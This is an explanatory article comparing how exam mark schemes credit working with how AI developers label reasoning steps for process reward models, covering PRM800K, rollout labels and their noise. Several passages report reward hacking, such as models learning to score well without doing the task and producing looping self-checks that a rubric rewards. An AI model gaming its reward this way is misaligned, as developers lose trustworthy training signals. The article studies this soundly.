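# What exam marking teaches about labelling the steps of AI reasoning

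## How exams give credit for working, and how AI developers label reasoning steps

A mark scheme sets out what earns each mark on an exam question. Mathematics mark schemes give credit for working as well as for answers, so a candidate who chooses a sound method but slips in the arithmetic keeps part of the marks. AI reasoning models are language models that write out a solution step by step before they answer. Since about 2022, their developers have similarly had people, and later other models, label individual steps as right or wrong. They have used the labels to pick out good solutions or to train the model further.

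Exam boards have worked on this problem for far longer than AI developers, and on a scale that exposes weaknesses in marking rules. Andrew Taylor, who heads the maths curriculum team at AQA, one of the boards that set school exams in England, speaks of hundreds of examiners and 200,000 scripts. He admits that consistency on that scale sometimes means giving no credit to work that seems to deserve some. The boards have also measured how often their markers agree. Their experience and measurements could help people who label the steps of an AI's solution, but how much depends on how similar the two jobs are.

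### Why the final answer is not enough

Exam boards worry mainly about wrong answers that hide real knowledge. Taylor gives the example of a student who multiplies by repeated addition. The sum gets complicated and the student will probably get it wrong, but examiners still try to give credit because the method could have led to a valid solution. If examiners marked only the answer, that student would get zero, the same as a student who left the page blank.

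AI developers share this worry, and they also have the opposite one, that a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One of their models learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned by imitating full solutions that people had written. When the researchers sampled 96 attempts per problem and used the same kind of scoring model to choose among them, the two models did about equally well on final answers, getting 16.6% and 14.8% wrong respectively. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. Their best system reduced this rate to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier model.

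Those error rates are averages over raters, who did not always agree. For the model that learned from answers alone, the error rate is 2.1% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The gap between the two models is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on who is marking.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, judged every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions had at least one wrong step. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct. Training based only on final answers rewards those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones. Method marks in exams are meant to give credit for correct steps even when the final answer is wrong.

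Some problems have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a proof consists entirely of its steps, and that models trained on numerical answers still often write invalid proofs.

### What each mark is for

British mathematics mark schemes use a small set of letters, in which M stands for a method mark. The English exam board Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance* describes it as a mark for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) requires a correct method that could lead to a correct answer. Under either definition, a slip in carrying out the method does not lose the mark.

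A stands for an accuracy mark, which rewards a correct result. Under Pearson's rules, a marker can give an A mark only if the candidate has earned the related M (method) mark. B stands for an independent mark, which rewards a correct statement or value regardless of how the candidate reached it. In AQA's example, a question about a circle carries one B mark for the centre and one for the radius. A student who gives the right centre but a radius of 36 instead of 6 earns only the first.

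Some method marks depend on earlier ones and are labelled "M dep" or "dM" in mark schemes. In an AQA example, a student must write 2x³ (M1), reach x³ = 3.375 (M1 dep) and find x = 1.5 (A1). A student who writes x² = 3.375 gets no marks, but one who writes only x³ = 3.375 and then gets the cube root wrong still earns both method marks, because nobody could reach that equation without doing the first step.

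Examiners give follow-through credit, written "ft", for later work that is right given an earlier wrong value. In one AQA example, a student writes down the wrong matrix and loses a B mark, but then multiplies that matrix correctly and earns both the method mark and the accuracy mark for the product. Follow-through on an accuracy mark is not automatic. In another AQA example, a student's answer follows properly from their own wrong equation, but the examiner withholds the last mark because the scheme lists it as A1, not A1ft.

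The lettered marks follow a general principle called positive marking. Candidates build up marks for the skills and knowledge they show, and markers deduct nothing for errors or omissions. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), the instructions to markers from the body that replaced the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), lists this principle first. Markers must keep reading after a mistake, even if it shows a fundamental misunderstanding early on, because the candidate may still earn marks later. Pearson Edexcel also tells its examiners to reward what candidates can do, but it makes an exception when a candidate misreads the question in a way that leaves it about as hard as before. The examiner then deducts two marks from any A or B marks gained in that part.

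The boards agree less about a correct answer with no working. AQA gives it full marks unless the mark scheme or the question requires working. Qualifications Scotland gives it no marks unless the instructions make an exception. Pearson Edexcel (2024) takes a position between the two. On a question worth one or two marks, the answer may sometimes imply the method, but on a longer question the examiner needs to see the method. So even boards that use much the same vocabulary have not agreed on whether a correct answer is evidence of correct reasoning.

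### A worked example

Take the question: find the stationary points of y = x³ − 6x² + 9x + 2. These are the points where the curve is momentarily flat. The derivative is 3x² − 12x + 9, which is zero at x = 1 and x = 3, so the answer is (1, 6) and (3, 2). Suppose a candidate answers in five steps:

1. At a stationary point the derivative must be zero.
2. The derivative is 3x² − 12x.
3. So 3x(x − 4) = 0.
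4. So x = 0 or x = 4.
5. The points are (0, 2) and (4, 6).

Step 2 is wrong because the candidate dropped the 9. The later steps are correct work on the wrong derivative. A mark scheme for the question might offer five marks, M1 A1 M1 A1 A1. The candidate's score would then depend on whether the last two are follow-through marks.

| Mark | What earns it | What the candidate wrote | No follow-through | Last two marks follow through |
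|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | An attempt to differentiate | 3x² − 12x, two terms right | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | The correct derivative | The 9 is missing | 0 | 0 |
| M1 | Setting the derivative found to zero and trying to solve | 3x(x − 4) = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | Both x-values | x = 0 and x = 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 | Both points | (0, 2) and (4, 6) | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5** |

The same page of working can earn 40% or 80%, depending on how the exam board wrote the mark scheme.

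Qualifications Scotland allows credit after an error only where the working is about as difficult as the working in the scheme. By losing the 9, this candidate turned a three-term quadratic into a quadratic that can be factorised at sight. A strict Scottish marker could decide that the new working is too easy by comparison and withhold marks that the table gives.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

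Much of the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward depends on the quality of the individual steps. Since people cannot read every attempt during training, developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step.

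The candidate above would get an outcome reward of zero, the same as for a page of nonsense. A small change to the question produces the opposite mistake. Suppose it had asked only for the values of y at the stationary points, which are 2 and 6. The candidate's wrong derivative gives x = 0 and x = 4, where y also happens to be 2 and 6. The outcome reward would now be full marks, and training would make the false derivative more likely next time.

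### How OpenAI built PRM800K

The best-known set of step labels comes from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels on steps would train a better scoring model than labels on answers. They used MATH, a set of competition-style problems whose answers a computer can check. They started with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback and taught it to write its solutions one step to a line. Then they hired people to label the lines.

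A labeller saw the problem, the model's solution and the correct final answer, but no reference solution. The researchers left out the reference solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one route, and included the answer because it can help people clear up their own misunderstandings. (Uesato and colleagues had shown their raters a reference solution.) Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral. The paper describes neutral in two ways that do not quite match. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The appendix on instructions uses it for steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but make no progress towards the solution.

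For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative, a practice called first-error labelling. The candidate's stationary-points solution would get a label for step 1, a negative label for step 2, and none for the next three steps, for which an exam board might give three marks.

The files that accompany OpenAI's *PRM800K* dataset include a labelled solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's first two steps state the goal and propose to factorise both numbers, and the labeller rated both 0, for neutral. In the third step the model factorises 200,000 wrongly. The labeller rated this step −1, rated some alternative versions of it, and then stopped, leaving the remaining thirteen steps unlabelled. In several of those steps the model correctly works out how many times 2 divides 20!, which doesn't depend on the earlier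 mistake, so an examiner could well have given a mark for it.

The researchers checked labellers' work in ways that would be mostly familiar to exam boards. Each labeller first labelled 30 screening questions, and only those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time went on to the main phase. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 check questions into each round of work. They used the results to drop labellers whose quality had slipped too far and to write teaching material on common mistakes.

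Lightman and colleagues chose solutions in a way that was less like an exam. They did not want to spend money on labelling obvious errors, so in each of ten rounds they picked wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, had people label them, and retrained the PRM. As a result, only about 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in a right answer, though 74% of the labelled steps were correct. The researchers collected nearly 1.1 million labels in all. After removing the quality checks and unfinished work, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

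To test the PRM, the researchers had the solution-writing model produce up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training. The solution that the PRM ranked highest had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. A model trained only on final answers did worse, as did taking the most common answer. The order was the same on 234 questions from recent American school exams and competitions, where the PRM reached 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

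This result seems to contradict Uesato and colleagues, who found that labels on steps and labels on answers led to similar final-answer error. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained on fewer than 10,000, and the later experiments suggest that step labels outperform answer labels only as their number grows. This explanation is plausible, and comparisons on smaller models with identical training solutions support it.

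The 78.2% figure measures how often the final answer was right, not how often the chosen solution was sound throughout. The researchers used the PRM only to choose among solutions. They deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model learns from a PRM's scores.

### Process rewards in 2026

Many developers have since taken that further step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts the uses of PRMs into two groups: ranking or guiding solutions while a model is answering, and supplying rewards in reinforcement learning. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds self-correction as a third use. In their version, the PRM finds the weakest step, and the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest.

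Human labels are now one source among several. Many developers use rollout labels, which they estimate by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it gets the right answer. Others do without step labels. Liu (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, asks a general-purpose model one yes/no question about each step and uses its answer as part of the reward. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate by more than twenty points over a standard method that rewards only outcomes. Process rewards have spread from mathematics to agents, which are models that act through a series of steps in some environment. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) lists work on web navigation and software engineering, and adds data analysis.

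Some of the newest systems work much like an exam marker with a mark scheme. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor errors, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. That score is the main part of the reward for the model that writes the proofs. For *QED-Nano* (2026), a small proof-writing model, another model graded each proof against a mark scheme written for the problem. Both systems give one score to the whole proof. Xie and colleagues instead assign credit to individual steps. A judge model matches each item in a problem's rubric (the usual AI term for a mark scheme) to the step it concerns, and only that step receives the credit or penalty.

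DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind Shao and colleagues' verifier, tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives three reasons. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. They also concluded that using a model as the judge leads to reward hacking, in which the model under training learns to score well without doing the task well. Exam boards have long experience with the first two problems but much less with the third.

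### Where exams and training differ

Three differences limit what developers can borrow from exam boards.

If an examiner gives a mark in error, the candidate's grade may be wrong, but the candidate's knowledge of calculus doesn't change. If a PRM gives credit in error, training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Training can also, in effect, deduct marks even when the developer follows the Scottish rule and never deducts a mark. GRPO, a common training method, samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts at the stationary points score 5, 5, 5 and 4. The last is below average, so training pushes the model away from it. If the other attempts had scored 2, the same 4 would be above average, and training would push the model towards it.

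AI models' solutions can also be far longer than anything an exam candidate writes. AQA's rule of thumb is about a mark a minute, so a five-mark question allows perhaps five minutes of writing. In 2023 the lengths were still comparable, as OpenAI discarded any test solution that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Two years later Shao and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens for a single attempt at a proof, and attempts at the hardest problems still reached the limit. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about the length of a novel, and a labeller would need several hours to read it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training on sequences of up to a million tokens.

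Finally, a model can be optimised against its marker. Exam candidates also tailor their answers to the mark scheme, and the boards have rules to stop them. If a candidate offers two conflicting methods and no final answer, AQA examiners mark both and award the lower score. But a candidate sits the paper once and gets the result weeks later, while a model in training may make many thousands of scored attempts, which give it many chances to find flaws in the scoring. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on PRMs as the main reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM which rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

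Xie and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on an overall rubric score. The rubric gave credit for visible checking and self-correction, and the model learned to produce both. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, 48.1% of its attempts fell into a loop of rewriting and rechecking steps, often without finishing. The share fell to 26.5% when credit was tied to individual steps and kept separate from the reward for the answer.

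## Deciding what a label on a step should mean

A labeller who calls a step good could mean at least four things: that the method is suitable, that the result is correct, that the step agrees with earlier steps, or that the solution is now likely to reach the right answer. Often all four are true at once, but in the stationary-points question above, some can be true of a step while others are false. The correct derivative there is 3x² − 12x + 9, and the correct x-values are 1 and 3. The table lists four lines that a solver might write.

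| Line | Suitable method? | Correct? | Agrees with earlier steps? | Likely to reach the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The derivative is 3x² − 12x" | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the solver notices the missing 9 |
| "So 3x(x − 4) = 0", after that derivative | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the solver goes back |
| "So x = 1 or x = 3", after that derivative | None visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The curve crosses the y-axis at (0, 2)" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the solver then differentiates |

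Mark schemes separate the first two questions by giving M marks for method and A marks for results. AI developers have more often asked for a single judgement that mixes several of the columns. Uesato and colleagues asked their raters to find the first "major mistake", which could be a false statement (correctness) or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution (prospects). OpenAI's labellers labelled a step positive when it was both correct and reasonable. A PRM trained on labels like these gives each step one number, and a low number could mean a bad method, a slip in a good one, or a true remark that doesn't advance the solution.

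### Method marks and rollout labels

AQA gives a method mark for "a correct method which could lead to a correct answer". A rollout label sounds like a way of measuring the same thing. If a model finishes the solution n times from a given step, and k of these completions end in the right answer, the label has two common versions:

- soft label = k/n
- hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

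A step's hard label depends on which model finishes the solution, so it measures something different from AQA's "could lead", despite the resemblance. Suppose two models each finish the stationary-points solution eight times, starting just after the line that drops the 9. Model A never rechecks the derivative and gets the wrong points every time, so the step's soft and hard labels are both 0. Model B rechecks the derivative in three of its eight attempts, restores the 9 and gets the right points, so the same step's soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and its hard label is 1. An examiner would give the step M1 A0 whichever model was going to finish the solution.

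An examiner giving a method mark ignores the slip and asks whether differentiating could work if done properly. A rollout starts from the slip and measures whether this particular model recovers. Model A's label therefore marks down a sound method, while Model B's hard label marks a false derivative as correct.

Rollout labels are still useful for what they measure. The figure of 0.375 is relevant to a developer deciding whether Model B should carry on from this line or start again. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far, and treats the number of successful completions as limited evidence of that probability. With eight completions and a true chance of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*,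 trains a model to predict the final reward at every point in a response, and says that such a prediction captures the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality". The expected outcome also depends on which model writes the rest of the response.

In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts future success is called a value model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that developers who train a PRM on rollout labels are really training a value model. This affects how to combine the step scores. Suppose a five-step solution scores 0.8 at every step. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole solution is correct is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If each score is the chance of eventually getting the right answer, the last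 0.8 already covers the whole solution, and multiplying would count the same doubt five times. In the paper's tests, using the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, but it worked worse than using the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a model acting as judge.

### Math-Shepherd

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early use of rollout labels. To label steps without paying human labellers, Wang, Li and colleagues borrowed an idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a position by exploring what follows from it. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model completed the solution from each step eight times, which gave them labels for about 440,000 solutions to problems from MATH and GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems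 that Uesato and colleagues had used.

To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 steps by hand. When a larger model finished the solution four times from each step, 86% of the hard labels matched the human ones. Two older automatic methods, which compared each step with reference solutions, reached at most 76%.

The accuracy of the hard labels then fell as the researchers added completions, although more sampling usually helps. A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one completion succeeds, so each added completion gives a wrong step another chance to be labelled correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that the step gets a 1 is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew. The researchers used hard labels anyway, because they were simpler to train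 on and the resulting PRM did about as well.

The 86% figure comes from favourable conditions. The problems were easy, and the model that finished the solutions had already trained on the same questions. When the researchers removed those questions from its training, label quality dropped markedly. Even so, their PRM picked out correct final answers on MATH better than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. They attribute this to having four times as much data, and to OpenAI's labellers having worked on GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models in the test. The test also measured final answers, which rollout labels are based on.

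### How much noise rollout labels contain

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared labels from rollouts, from a language model acting as judge, and from the people who labelled PRM800K. They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the percentage of sound solutions it passes. In a separate test, each PRM chose the best of eight solutions, and its choice was scored only on the final answer.

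| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | Average F1 | Right final answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On grade-school problems the rollout labels were the best of the three. On olympiad problems they were far behind, and the PRM trained on them passed only 41% of sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels passed 87%. A likely reason is that a capable model rarely fails on an easy problem after a correct step, so a failure is good evidence of an error, but on a hard problem it often fails even after a correct step. This fits an earlier result that surprised Uesato and colleagues. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right,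 and its scores agreed better with human labels on the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. They used only grade-school problems and warned that the effect might be specific to such problems.

The ranking reverses in the last column of the table, but by only a point. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three PRMs.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with the human marks in ProcessBench to find where the labels go wrong. Labels that placed the first error too early were mostly on problems that the finishing model could seldom solve. For the more capable models examined, labels that placed it too late were mostly on problems the model usually solved, because it repaired mistakes along the way. To correct the labels, *SCAN* divides the soft label by the model's success rate on the problem from scratch, with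 a maximum of 1. If a model solves a problem in 50% of attempts from scratch, and in 40% of attempts after a certain step, the step's corrected label is 0.8. Together with a softer treatment of the steps just before the apparent error, this raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. The division adjusts for a weak model, but it doesn't show whether the model succeeded in that 40% of attempts by following the step or by repairing it.

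*Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that repair has become a bigger problem with reflective models, which often go back over earlier steps. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K. The hard labels' accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across the seven models used to finish the solutions. The largest, a general model with 32 billion parameters, produced less accurate labels than a specialised maths model with 1.5 billion.

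One of their examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly factors 10,101 into 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. In another example, the same PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

To reduce the first kind of error, Xie, Xu and colleagues had a language model read the successful completions and discount any that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step. This raised the labels' accuracy, measured against human labels, to between 66.7% and 71.0%. The trained PRM improved more, with its F1 on ProcessBench rising from 30.4 to 44.3. It reached 57.4 when they also let the PRM revise labels that differed sharply from its own scores. Zhang and colleagues got about the same F1 from human labels, though their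 PRM had different training data.

Researchers disagree about what to do with a step from which only one or two completions succeed. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds for calling a step correct, and each increase made their PRM worse. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with problems that include images, finds that steps labelled positive on very few successes behave in training like wrongly labelled ones, often because the model corrected itself later. Both findings could be right, because a stricter threshold turns all these steps into negative examples, including correct ones that are hard to finish from. Leaving these steps out of the training data would avoid both labelling wrong steps as correct and labelling correct steps as wrong.

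Other developers have changed how they estimate success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move a model towards the known right answer, and its labels beat rollout labels at finding errors on ProcessBench. But these labels still estimate progress towards the answer rather than whether a step is correct, and the 481 step would be wrong however often a model recovered from it.

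### Right answers from wrong working

Rollout labels and outcome rewards both treat a right answer as a sign of sound working. Exams do the same within limits. An accuracy (A) mark depends on the related method (M) mark, but AQA lets a correct answer imply the method. In one example, a student who writes only −29 as the solution to an equation gets all three marks, including two for method.

Examiners sometimes infer a method even from a wrong answer. In another AQA example, the correct calculation is 6 × 5 × 4 + 4 × 3 × 2 = 144. A student who writes only 2880 gets two marks out of three as a "special case", because multiplying the two parts instead of adding them gives 2880.

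These inferences are safe when few wrong methods lead to the answer. Mark scheme writers can check this for one question, and can require working if they are worried. A developer training a model on many thousands of problems cannot check each one by hand, and models sometimes reach right answers through faulty working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the errors behind such answers into six types. These include two errors that cancel out, a numerical coincidence, a search that finds the right solutions without showing that there are no others, and a "miracle step", where invalid working is suddenly followed by the correct answer. The line "So x = 1 or x = 3" in the first table would be a miracle step.

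*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an extreme case. The problem is to find how many bones a shark has in an invented world, and one of the paper's experimental models correctly answers 11. But its working is about canned peas and chicken wings, which aren't in the problem, and sets every quantity to 0.

It is harder to say how often right answers come from wrong working. Uesato and colleagues found rates between 3.4% and 19.8% on grade-school problems, depending on how they trained the model and chose its answers. When Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers to problems at four levels of difficulty, flawed working became more common as the problems got harder.

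*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) scored the working of 14 models on 150 new problems. Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10 for process, and the paper calls these lucky guesses. The 6.6% shows that some right answers come with poor working, but it doesn't show how many were guesses, because the score depends on more than whether the steps are valid. A judge model first works out what share of the steps is valid, using a short list of assertions that a solution needs. The formula then takes off up to 3 points if the solution is longer or shorter than the reference, and up to 5 for an early first error. A ten-step solution to a problem with a five-step reference would score 1 if its first step were wrong and the other nine were valid. The judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.64 with those of human annotators.

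PRMs are supposed to catch these cases. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step, and every PRM except the researchers' own new models found the error in fewer than half of them on average. Two of the PRMs started from the same base model but had different training labels. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found 3.8% of the errors, and the one trained on PRM800K's human labels found 38.2%. When a flawed solution is heading for the right answer, its completions tend to succeed, so training on rollout labels leads the PRM to approve it. The problem also appears in engineering, where an arithmetic check and a model judge together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps inside correct answers in *EngTrace* (2025).

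A simple safeguard is to label the answer and the working separately. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judged whether the final answer was right and, independently, where the first error was, so a solution could be recorded as having a correct answer and a wrong step.

The annotators marked the earliest false statement even if the solver later corrected it. *Miracle Steps* instead tells its judge model to ignore "1+1=3" if the solver immediately corrects it. Exam candidates can withdraw work by crossing it out, and AQA's examiners mark only what remains, unless the candidate has crossed out everything and replaced none of it. Models have no agreed way to cross out a step in their written reasoning, so whoever writes the labelling instructions has to choose a rule, and the choice changes how many steps count as wrong.

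### Labels for different kinds of error

Keeping the answer apart from the working still leaves one label for each step. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) split that label into three yes/no labels, which their model, PathFinder-PRM, gives to each step. The first is for mathematical errors, such as bad arithmetic, a misapplied formula or an invalid inference. The derivative with the missing 9 would fail this one. The second is for inconsistency with the question or with earlier steps, and "So x = 1 or x = 3" would fail it. The third, called correctness, requires the step to be both free of errors and a good next move.

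The training set has about 400,000 solutions, of which about 345,000 come from PRM800K. The researchers took OpenAI's positive label to mean that a step passes on all three counts, and its neutral label to mean that it has no errors but isn't the best step to take. Negative labels don't include the kind of error the labeller saw, so the researchers had another language model identify it, and threw out cases where the model found nothing wrong. The remaining 55,000 solutions came from a weaker model and already had rollout labels. The researchers again used a language model to add the new labels, and kept them only where they were compatible with the rollout labels.

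PathFinder-PRM evaluates each step in two passes. The first predicts the two error labels at the same time, so neither prediction affects the other. The second uses those predictions to estimate the probability that the step is correct, which becomes the score. To see whether the extra labels helped, the researchers also trained a version with a single error label and versions that predicted only correctness. Besides ProcessBench, they used PRMBench, which tests for subtler faults such as circular logic, and a search test in which the PRM chooses among a model's possible next steps.

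| Version | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench | Right answers in guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All training data** | | | |
| Two error labels, then correctness | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3% |
| One error label, then correctness | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4% |
| Correctness only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5% |
| **PRM800K data only** | | | |
| Two error labels, then correctness | 65.2 | 65.0 | 46.9% |
| Correctness only | 64.9 | 64.4 | 45.0% |

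With all the data, the extra labels add two or three points on each test. With the PRM800K data alone, they add 0.3 on ProcessBench and 0.6 on PRMBench, which could easily be chance. The search result is also weaker than the average suggests. That average covers six sets of problems, and the whole advantage over the correctness-only version comes from about six more problems solved on two small competition sets. On the other four sets combined, the correctness-only version did slightly better.

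On PRMBench, the extra labels raised the soundness score from 65.7 to 70.8 but lowered the score for spotting redundant or circular steps from 62.1 to 58.9. Asking specifically about errors seems to have made the model better at finding them but worse at detecting steps that achieve nothing.

A single label with more data can also do better. Zhang and colleagues' PRM of the same size scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. They trained it on about 1.5 million solutions with one label per step, keeping only solutions where rollouts and a judge model agreed on the location of the error.

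The main limitation for anyone hoping to borrow from exam boards is that PathFinder-PRM does not separate method from accuracy. It counts both a misapplied formula and an arithmetic slip as mathematical errors, although an examiner would withhold the M mark for the first and only the A mark for the second. The experiment gives modest support to splitting labels in general, but it doesn't test the split that mark schemes make.

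### One label or several

The first argument for a single label is cost. Human labellers are expensive, and every extra question about a step takes more of their time and gives them one more thing to disagree about. Rollouts cost less than human labellers but still take a lot of computation. For *Beyond the First Error*, labelling nearly a million steps with eight completions each took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 83 seconds of processor time per step. A single definition of error also allows shortcuts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) looks for the first wrong step by testing the middle of a solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. For a 16-step solution, it tests about four steps instead of all 16. This works only if each solution has one point where it goes from right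 to wrong.

Simplicity also matters. Math-Shepherd tried OpenAI's three categories of good, neutral and bad, found little difference from using two, and kept two. Training needs a single reward, so a developer who uses several labels must also decide how much each one counts. Exam boards also combine a candidate's M and A marks into one total, but they set the weights for each question in the mark scheme, where anyone can see them. When labellers give one overall verdict, each of them has to decide the weights privately.

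The main reason to use several labels is that a single label loses information. A developer can merge separate labels later but can't recover them from a merged one, as Pala and colleagues found when they needed a language model to guess why OpenAI's labellers had rejected a step. The kind of error also affects what to do next. A model that slipped while using a sound method needs to redo one line, but a model that chose the wrong method needs to start again.

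The evidence is strongest for labelling correctness separately from likelihood of success. The two differ most on hard problems and with models that correct themselves, and such problems and models have become more common since Math-Shepherd. Recording both takes little extra work, because a developer who has run the rollouts can store k and n beside a verdict on the step instead of converting them into a verdict. None of these experiments tried separate labels for method and accuracy, so the case for them rests on exam practice and the reasoning above. Labellers could start with a sample of the negative steps in PRM800K and record whether each one was a bad method or a slip in a good one. A comparison like Pala and colleagues' would then show whether a PRM learns more from the two labels than from one.

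## Choosing how finely to divide a solution

Somebody has to decide how much of a solution each label covers. In an exam, a mark covers a decision or a result, however many lines it takes. A candidate who finds the stationary points in three lines can earn the same five marks as one who takes twelve. One line can earn several marks, as x³ = 3.375 did in the AQA example, and a line that copies out the question earns none. Pearson Edexcel tells its markers not to subdivide marks, so a candidate who partly knows how to differentiate can't get half of an M1. The writer of the mark scheme has already decided which pieces of work deserve separate credit.

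Most PRMs score pieces that a simple rule cuts from the text. OpenAI made this easy by training its model to write one step per line, but most models don't separate their steps so consistently. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step after every line break and full stop, then joins any fragment of fewer than five tokens to the previous step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also uses a rule-based splitter, which allows 10 to 2,048 tokens per step and at most 50 steps per solution. Under those limits, a step can be a short equation or about three pages of text.

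*A Survey of Process Reward Models* says that the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends, and that a PRM may penalise valid reasoning because the solution was divided in an awkward place. If a model writes "The derivative is" and puts 3x² − 12x + 9 on the next line, the first line contains nothing that could be right or wrong.

### Dividing the question gives away the method

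Exam researchers ran into this problem when they moved maths questions onto computers. A human marker can divide up the working after reading it. If a computer receives only what candidates type into answer boxes, somebody has to divide the question beforehand so that it can give partial credit.

McGuire, Youngson and colleagues (2002), in *Partial Credit in Mathematics Exams*, tested the effect on 42 pupils at two Scottish schools who were about to sit Higher maths. The Scottish Qualifications Authority supplied three half-hour papers, with a marking scheme that gave credit for each key skill. The researchers turned each paper into three computer formats:

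- **No steps:** pupils entered only their final answers.
- **Compulsory steps:** pupils also had to answer a series of smaller questions leading to each final answer.
- **Optional steps:** pupils saw the plain question and could call up the smaller questions. This cost no marks, but gave them more to answer in the same time.

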